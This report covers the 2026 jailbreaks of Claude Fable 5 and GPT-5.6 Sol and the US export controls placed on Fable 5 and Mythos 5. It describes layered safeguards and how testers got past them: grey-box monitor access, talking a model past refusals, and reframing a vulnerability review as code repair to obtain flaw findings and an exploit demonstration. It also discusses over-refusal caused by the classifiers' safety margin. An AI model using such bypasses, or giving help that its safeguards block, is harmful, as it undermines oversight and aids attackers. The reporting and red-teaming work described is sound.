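# The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and why only one led to export controls

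## What are the two models, and what is a universal jailbreak?

In the summer of 2026, outside testers got past the cyber safeguards of two of the most capable AI models on the market, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department responded to the Fable 5 finding with an order (the June directive) that put Fable 5 and a related model under export controls. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 Sol finding itself on 9 July, the day it released the model to the public, and there is no report of an export control on OpenAI.

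### The models and their government tester

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that redirect most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and at launch it went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives Anthropic's strongest models to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had started the programme in April with a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public until it had better protections against misuse.

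According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never trigger the hand-over to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5. So the safeguards are almost the only difference between the two products. Anyone with ordinary access to Fable 5 who completely removed its cyber safeguards would have the hacking skills of Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the strongest of any model in the world.

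GPT-5.6 Sol is the flagship of a family of three models; the other two, Terra and Luna, are smaller and cheaper. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company first offered the family to a small group of partners on 26 June, in a limited preview that the US government had requested. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July, along with the full version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards.

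In the card, OpenAI rates Sol "High" for cybersecurity on its risk scale, below the top level, "Critical". A High model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model could, among other things, build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI tested Sol on widely used, hardened software, including web browsers, the model investigated for days and produced parts of attacks, but never a complete one.

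ExploitBench offers a partial comparison of the two models' raw hacking skill. It measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the general release, gives Sol 73.5% and Mythos 5 78%. OpenAI ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so Sol's score reflects the ability behind the safeguards and is a poor guide to what an ordinary user can get. On this one benchmark, the two companies were guarding skills of roughly similar strength.

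The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tested the safeguards of both models. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and it tests leading AI models before and after their release, using access that developers give voluntarily. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes collaborations in which Anthropic and OpenAI supply tools and safeguard details that they don't make public. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive.

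### How the safeguards work

Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep a model from giving users harmful help. Both companies build them in layers because they assume each layer will sometimes fail.

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones. This training is the innermost layer of protection. Separate automated checks called classifiers flag or block harmful requests or answers. OpenAI says that in GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model that can reason about the conversation assesses what kind of threat, if any, an answer would pose and blocks high-risk answers.

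For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes an answer. If the activations look dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user until a further check has judged the content. On deliberately difficult test cases, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber material it should have caught, leaving the rest to the other layers of protection.

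Fable 5's classifiers work similarly, except that a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this zone the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin causes needless refusals, but it also means that a request that slips past the classifier may still fall within the margin and give an attacker nothing useful.

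Monitors also search many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. OpenAI may then watch a suspicious account more closely, restrict its access to cyber capabilities, or ban it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly so that its staff can reconstruct new attacks.

Security professionals who prove their identity can join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and use the models under looser restrictions, much as Glasswing members use Mythos 5. This lets the companies keep strict limits on the public versions without shutting out the people who defend computer systems.

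### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works only for one kind of request or task. A universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

The two companies define a universal jailbreak slightly differently. OpenAI's definition is close to the one just given and emphasizes reuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) emphasizes what the attacker gains, describing a universal jailbreak as one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". The two definitions will cover the same attacks in most cases, but they could differ on a trick that works on many requests of only one kind, since it is reusable but not broad.

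Anthropic also divides non-universal jailbreaks into two classes. In a minor jailbreak, the request gets past the classifier but stays within the safety margin or, at most, is ambiguous. In a narrow harmful jailbreak, the request produces a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic would usually rate this as low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do only that one thing. The division is useful, though Anthropic published it while defending its own model and placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported until then in the minor class.

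A jailbreak's breadth matters so much in cybersecurity because serious hacking is agentic, meaning the model uses tools over many steps to do a long task such as searching software for flaws. OpenAI says a useful cyber operation takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's costs grow exponentially.

Suppose a trick gets past the safeguards 95 times in 100, and a task has 100 steps that each depend on it. The chance that the trick works at every step is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. A real attacker can back up and try again after a block, as the automated attacker in one of Anthropic's internal tests did over 400 turns. But retries take time, and flagged activity can trigger a review of the whole account. A reliable universal jailbreak lets the attacker avoid most of these retries and flags, because the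 same method works throughout the task.

Testers therefore want to know whether a jailbreak works across many tasks, and whether the model still performs well under it, since the contorted inputs that fool a classifier can also confuse the model. OpenAI checked both with the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found, using CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its defences, the figure fell to zero, though only for that one attack. UK AISI searched for others and reported universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing up to the launch.

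UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 with grey-box access, meaning it could see part of the safeguards' inner workings. Its testers could read the reasoning of the monitor that judges conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy the monitor applies, and saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access is meant to speed up the search for weaknesses. Because a criminal would not have it, it is harder to say how long an outsider would need to find the same weaknesses.

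OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them completely. Both companies aim to make them slow and expensive to find. If they are right, a regulator learns little from the mere existence of a jailbreak and more from what it unlocks, how much work it took to find, and how quickly the developer can notice and stop it.

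### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Cyber safeguards are hard to design because defenders and attackers may send a model the same requests, word for word, in the first part of their work. A ban on instructions for nerve gas, for example, mostly avoids this problem. Suppose a program crashes when it opens a malformed file. A defender wants to find the flaw, reproduce the crash to confirm the problem is real, and write a fix. An attacker also has to find the flaw and reproduce the crash before using it to take control of the machine.

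OpenAI concludes that blocking too much is itself a security risk, because defenders lose a tool for testing and patching their systems while attackers carry on with other models, including freely downloadable ones. It adds that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets, which favours defenders for now. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic also makes the underlying point, that attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, when it explains why its classifiers have to cover so much.

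The two companies nevertheless set different limits on cybersecurity help. OpenAI's policy allows any user to get help with debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits malicious work, such as developing advanced malware for indiscriminate use, and riskier research, such as long agentic searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and set Fable 5's classifiers to block it. Asking the model to read some code and point out its weaknesses could therefore be ordinary use of GPT-5.6 Sol but, if the request got through, a jailbreak of Fable 5. The June finding concerned this kind of request. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

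### Export controls and the order of events

An export control is a legal restriction on giving foreign countries or foreign nationals access to a technology. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". The bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that such a release counts as an export to the person's country of nationality, so a Californian laboratory that shows controlled designs to a French engineer on its staff has exported them to France. (Permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt.) It is not obvious how this applies to a chatbot, because someone who types questions into Fable 5 receives answers, not the model's code.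 A law firm's client note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned companies that the deemed-export rule could cover foreign employees who use such a model only through office software that sends requests to it.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
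|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing members | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the June directive; Anthropic disables both models for all customers | Greenberg Traurig |
| 26 June | The US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
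| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, with a rollout planned over 24 hours | OpenAI |

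## What was found in Fable 5?

Three groups outside Anthropic reported weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. In tests before the launch, UK AISI got the model to answer hacking questions and carry out some steps of longer attacks. Soon after the launch, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" the model. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to repair flaws in code that it had refused to review for security problems. Amazon's finding led to the June directive, although on the public evidence UK AISI had got further.

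### UK AISI's brief test

Anthropic gave UK AISI the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and let the institute test them as it saw fit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports the interim findings. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days they extended it to agentic tasks, where it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps with its tools. The jailbreak did not work reliably through a complete long task, but the testers were still modifying it and thought it might succeed.

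In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that outside testers had so far found no universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks, although UK AISI "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". This is accurate, but the post doesn't mention that a working jailbreak for single questions already existed.

UK AISI's attack worked on questions in more than one area, so it wasn't narrow, but it was too unreliable on long tasks to count as a universal jailbreak. As of 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

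UK AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so it warned that the hours and days of effort involved did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models.

Other testers had less success. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work by Anthropic's estimate, and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked for one fairly simple task. However, the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. One testing firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite Fable-like safeguards, but needed five days just to adapt its method to the launch version. Another firm, ALICE, completed none of the tasks Anthropic had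 set, but noticed that the safeguards were inconsistent in blocking borderline requests, which could help both attackers and defenders. Amazon's researchers soon found much the same weakness.

### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Pliny is known for jailbreaking AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said on X that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

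Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. According to Anthropic, Pliny had got the model to continue after a conversational refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

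The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Trained refusals are safeguards too, so talking a model out of them can be a jailbreak in the ordinary sense even if the classifiers aren't bypassed. But if the information in the answers was already public, an attacker gained very little. Outsiders can't settle the factual part of the dispute, because a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer and Anthropic holds the logs. The system prompt matters least, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

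Pliny's claim may still have had some influence in Washington. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributes the administration's alarm to reports from Amazon and from "another cybersecurity researcher", whom it doesn't name. On 12 June, Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

### The Amazon finding

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Project Glasswing. Its researchers tested Fable 5 within days of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that the researchers documented a way to get information usable in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else.

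It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Amazon has not published its paper. The fullest description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. She created some of the first bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026).

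By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they presented the job as ordinary code repair, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, doing much of this work by hand.

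Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be much the same thing. A good way to test a repair is to trigger the flaw in the old version and check that the same attempt fails in the new one. Such a test can also serve as a "proof of concept", code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the proof of concept had alarmed the White House. He explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that a proof of concept can show attackers how to break in but also helps security teams understand what they have to protect. He said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn one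 into a fully autonomous attack.

### Did the method unlock Mythos's hacking skills?

Only fragments of the government's case are public, and most come from unnamed people. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's letter contained no detailed explanation of the national security concern. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said Amazon's researchers had reached portions of the Mythos model that threaten national security. Anthropic objected that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same, but officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. One official said that other models posed no such threat because none surpassed the level set by Mythos.

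White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest public statement in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware covered. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could in principle expose the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic says this one didn't, citing mainly its tests of other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the at least eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

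If that is right, someone who repeated Amazon's experiment would gain nothing by using Fable 5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result and hasn't published the transcripts. But Amazon and the government have the paper and can use GPT-5.5, so they could easily check the claim.

A more important limit is that the tests cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic calls relatively simple. They don't show what Fable 5 would find with the same approach on difficult code, where a stronger model might notice flaws that weaker ones miss. Stamos pointed out that nobody can give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon doesn't claim otherwise. Still, no published experiment shows where the method stops working.

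Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that a jailbreaker would have gained most from Mythos 5's ability to build exploits. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a rough description, Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. In another test, the models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Going by the published descriptions, Amazon's researchers mostly got help with finding flaws, where Mythos 5's advantage is small, and got a single exploit simple enough for Haiku 4.5 to build.

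Many security specialists also thought the government had overreacted. Stamos organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures on the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process in future.

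According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they don't consider an offensive capability. They listed GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi among the alternatives that could do the same work, a claim that agrees with Anthropic's tests. But they went too far when they wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, because the Firefox results show a tenfold lead over Opus 4.8 in building exploits. Moussouris also acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of how security professionals regard this kind of code review, but it adds no information about Amazon's experiment.

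### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Moussouris says it wasn't. She argues that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that defenders need AI models that can help with their daily work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, calling it "the system working as intended".

Anthropic has described the finding in different ways. On 12 June it wrote of a "narrow potential jailbreak", while its officials were telling the government that the report revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June it was calling the technique a "reported bypass", in a post where it used "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms. By then it had also trained a new classifier to block the technique. It described the finding as a borderline case involving routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

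The answer depends on what Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. After restoring the model, Anthropic published its most detailed account of this, which sorts requests by risk:

| Request | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Benign | Allow |
| Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
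| Finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Developing exploits | High-risk dual use | Block |

Amazon's finding falls into several of these rows. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to carry out simple repairs. When Fable 5 identified the flaws, it gave the kind of help it had just refused to give, although Anthropic considers that help low-risk when other models can do the same. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse, because Anthropic says in the same account that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and Fable 5 produced a simple one. It is therefore fair to call at least that part of the finding a "jailbreak" and, on the available evidence, a "minor" one. Anthropic published these categories after the dispute, so they may partly reflect it.

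Critics of the controls are also a little too quick to treat defensive requests as harmless. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same repair requests to look for weak points. The repair itself shows where every unrepaired copy of the program is still weak. Anthropic concedes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. It also cites the security community's long-standing view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. That may well be true, but an attacker who finds a flaw with Fable 5 won't disclose it.

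An attacker gains little from having a model find a flaw that is already in a public catalogue or is simple enough for a freely available model to find. A list of unknown flaws in widely used software would be far more valuable, but according to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used code whose flaws were already public or which they had planted themselves. They showed that rewording a request could get around a refusal, but not whether the same approach would have found new flaws.

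Moussouris also claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first point but right that defenders would be worse off. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's specific technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such work now falls back to the weaker Opus 4.8.

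### What is still unknown

A week after the shutdown, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* said that nobody outside knew how severe the jailbreak was, or whether it was one at all. Anthropic has since provided some details, but neither Amazon nor the government has published a technical account. The closest thing to an official technical opinion is Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Moussouris reached her own conclusions in her review, but Anthropic chose her and supplied the paper.

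The government may have had other evidence. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, but did not say what the companies told them. Semafor reported the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic told it that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

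Amazon's paper probably contains the most useful missing evidence. The researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, so they may be able to say whether Fable 5 found more than Opus, the weaker model. If the two found about the same, Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, but if Fable 5 found much more, the officials had some reason for alarm.

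## How did the Fable 5 finding lead to export controls, and what ended them?

The US government put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls about a day after it heard of Amazon's finding, and withdrew the controls 18 days later. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to its future models. Officials gave several reasons for the order, and the jailbreak alone doesn't explain all of its terms.

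### From Amazon's warning to the letter

When Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Jassy described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

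On Friday, 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the model off the market. The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official claims the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Amodei then argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Nolan cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

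Sacks later said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic's side says it never refused. Both accounts may be partly true because of the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic announced the eventual fix, a new classifier, 18 days later. In 90 minutes it could realistically only have withdrawn the model, which it didn't do until it had a legal order. Amodei may therefore have turned down the demand he was given without refusing to fix the problem.

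Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### What Lutnick ordered

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, according to the Bloomberg text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This meant Anthropic first needed specific permission from the Commerce Department. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists what counted as a transfer: sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security revised or rescinded it.

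Organisations incorporated abroad also count as foreign persons. So the order covered a customer in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company might have needed some of those staff to repair the safeguards.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic concluded that it had to disable them for everyone, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, but those organisations could employ foreign nationals. When Lutnick later allowed some of them to use the model again, he explicitly exempted their foreign employees from the controls.

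### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation.

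Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, let the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

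According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, covered only model weights, the numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required for.

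Treating access as an export was a bigger step, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable 5. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. As Mayer Brown points out, such a bill implies that the bureau doesn't already have that power.

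The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's skill by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can use it to work out the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot controlled technology.

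The order's worldwide reach is also hard to justify. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to Canadians and Danes as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills lend some factual support to concerns about foreign military intelligence, but says that basing a worldwide requirement on them is unprecedented.

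The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he called the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested that dangerous answers might count as technology, since they could contain information necessary to develop or use software for cyberattacks. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign access to Fable 5 by arguing that the model's safeguards were too weak to block such answers. This is probably the best legal argument for the order, and it would make the order's legality depend partly on how serious the jailbreak was. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

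Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

In a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one.

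### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the letter, Lutnick gave a different reason from the one officials gave the press. He warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. The letter included no evidence for this and, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, didn't mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning.

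Officials talked to reporters about the jailbreak, but more about Anthropic's behaviour. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said the experience had damaged trust. Several sources told the network that the government had clearly told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of President Trump's 2 June executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. Fox Business also reported that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. No published evidence supports that claim, and Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique contradict it. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

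In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on that basis would essentially stop the release of new frontier models if every developer faced the same rule. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

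A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved its deployment. If that is true, the charge of recklessness can fairly apply only to how Anthropic handled the warning three days later, not to the launch. But the claim comes from the company's side, and such an approval would have had little legal force because the executive order creates no licensing requirement.

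Kessler gave a third account in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's work. He didn't describe any result. Anthropic reported that CAISI had a favourable opinion of Fable 5's original safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless the evaluation concerned the model's capabilities or who might get access to it.

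### Other motives reported in the press

There is some evidence that officials were already worried about who had Mythos. In the weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations to receive access, and the administration approved it. The company later added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report summarised in the Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, two unnamed White House officials said Anthropic did not promptly tell the government about the additions. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China.

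Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware (*SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*). SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Duncan (2026) reported in the Post article *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that officials had considered export controls over the episode but held back after Anthropic revoked the access. The National Security Agency was reportedly still pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

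This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak doesn't easily explain. Mythos 5 never had the cyber safeguards that Amazon's researchers got around in Fable 5, so the bypass made it no more dangerous. Concern about Mythos 5's customers would be a reason to restrict it, and would also fit Lutnick's choice of a rule about diversion to foreign military intelligence. But he may have covered both products simply because they share an underlying model.

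Critics suspected that the export controls were retaliation for a separate dispute. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

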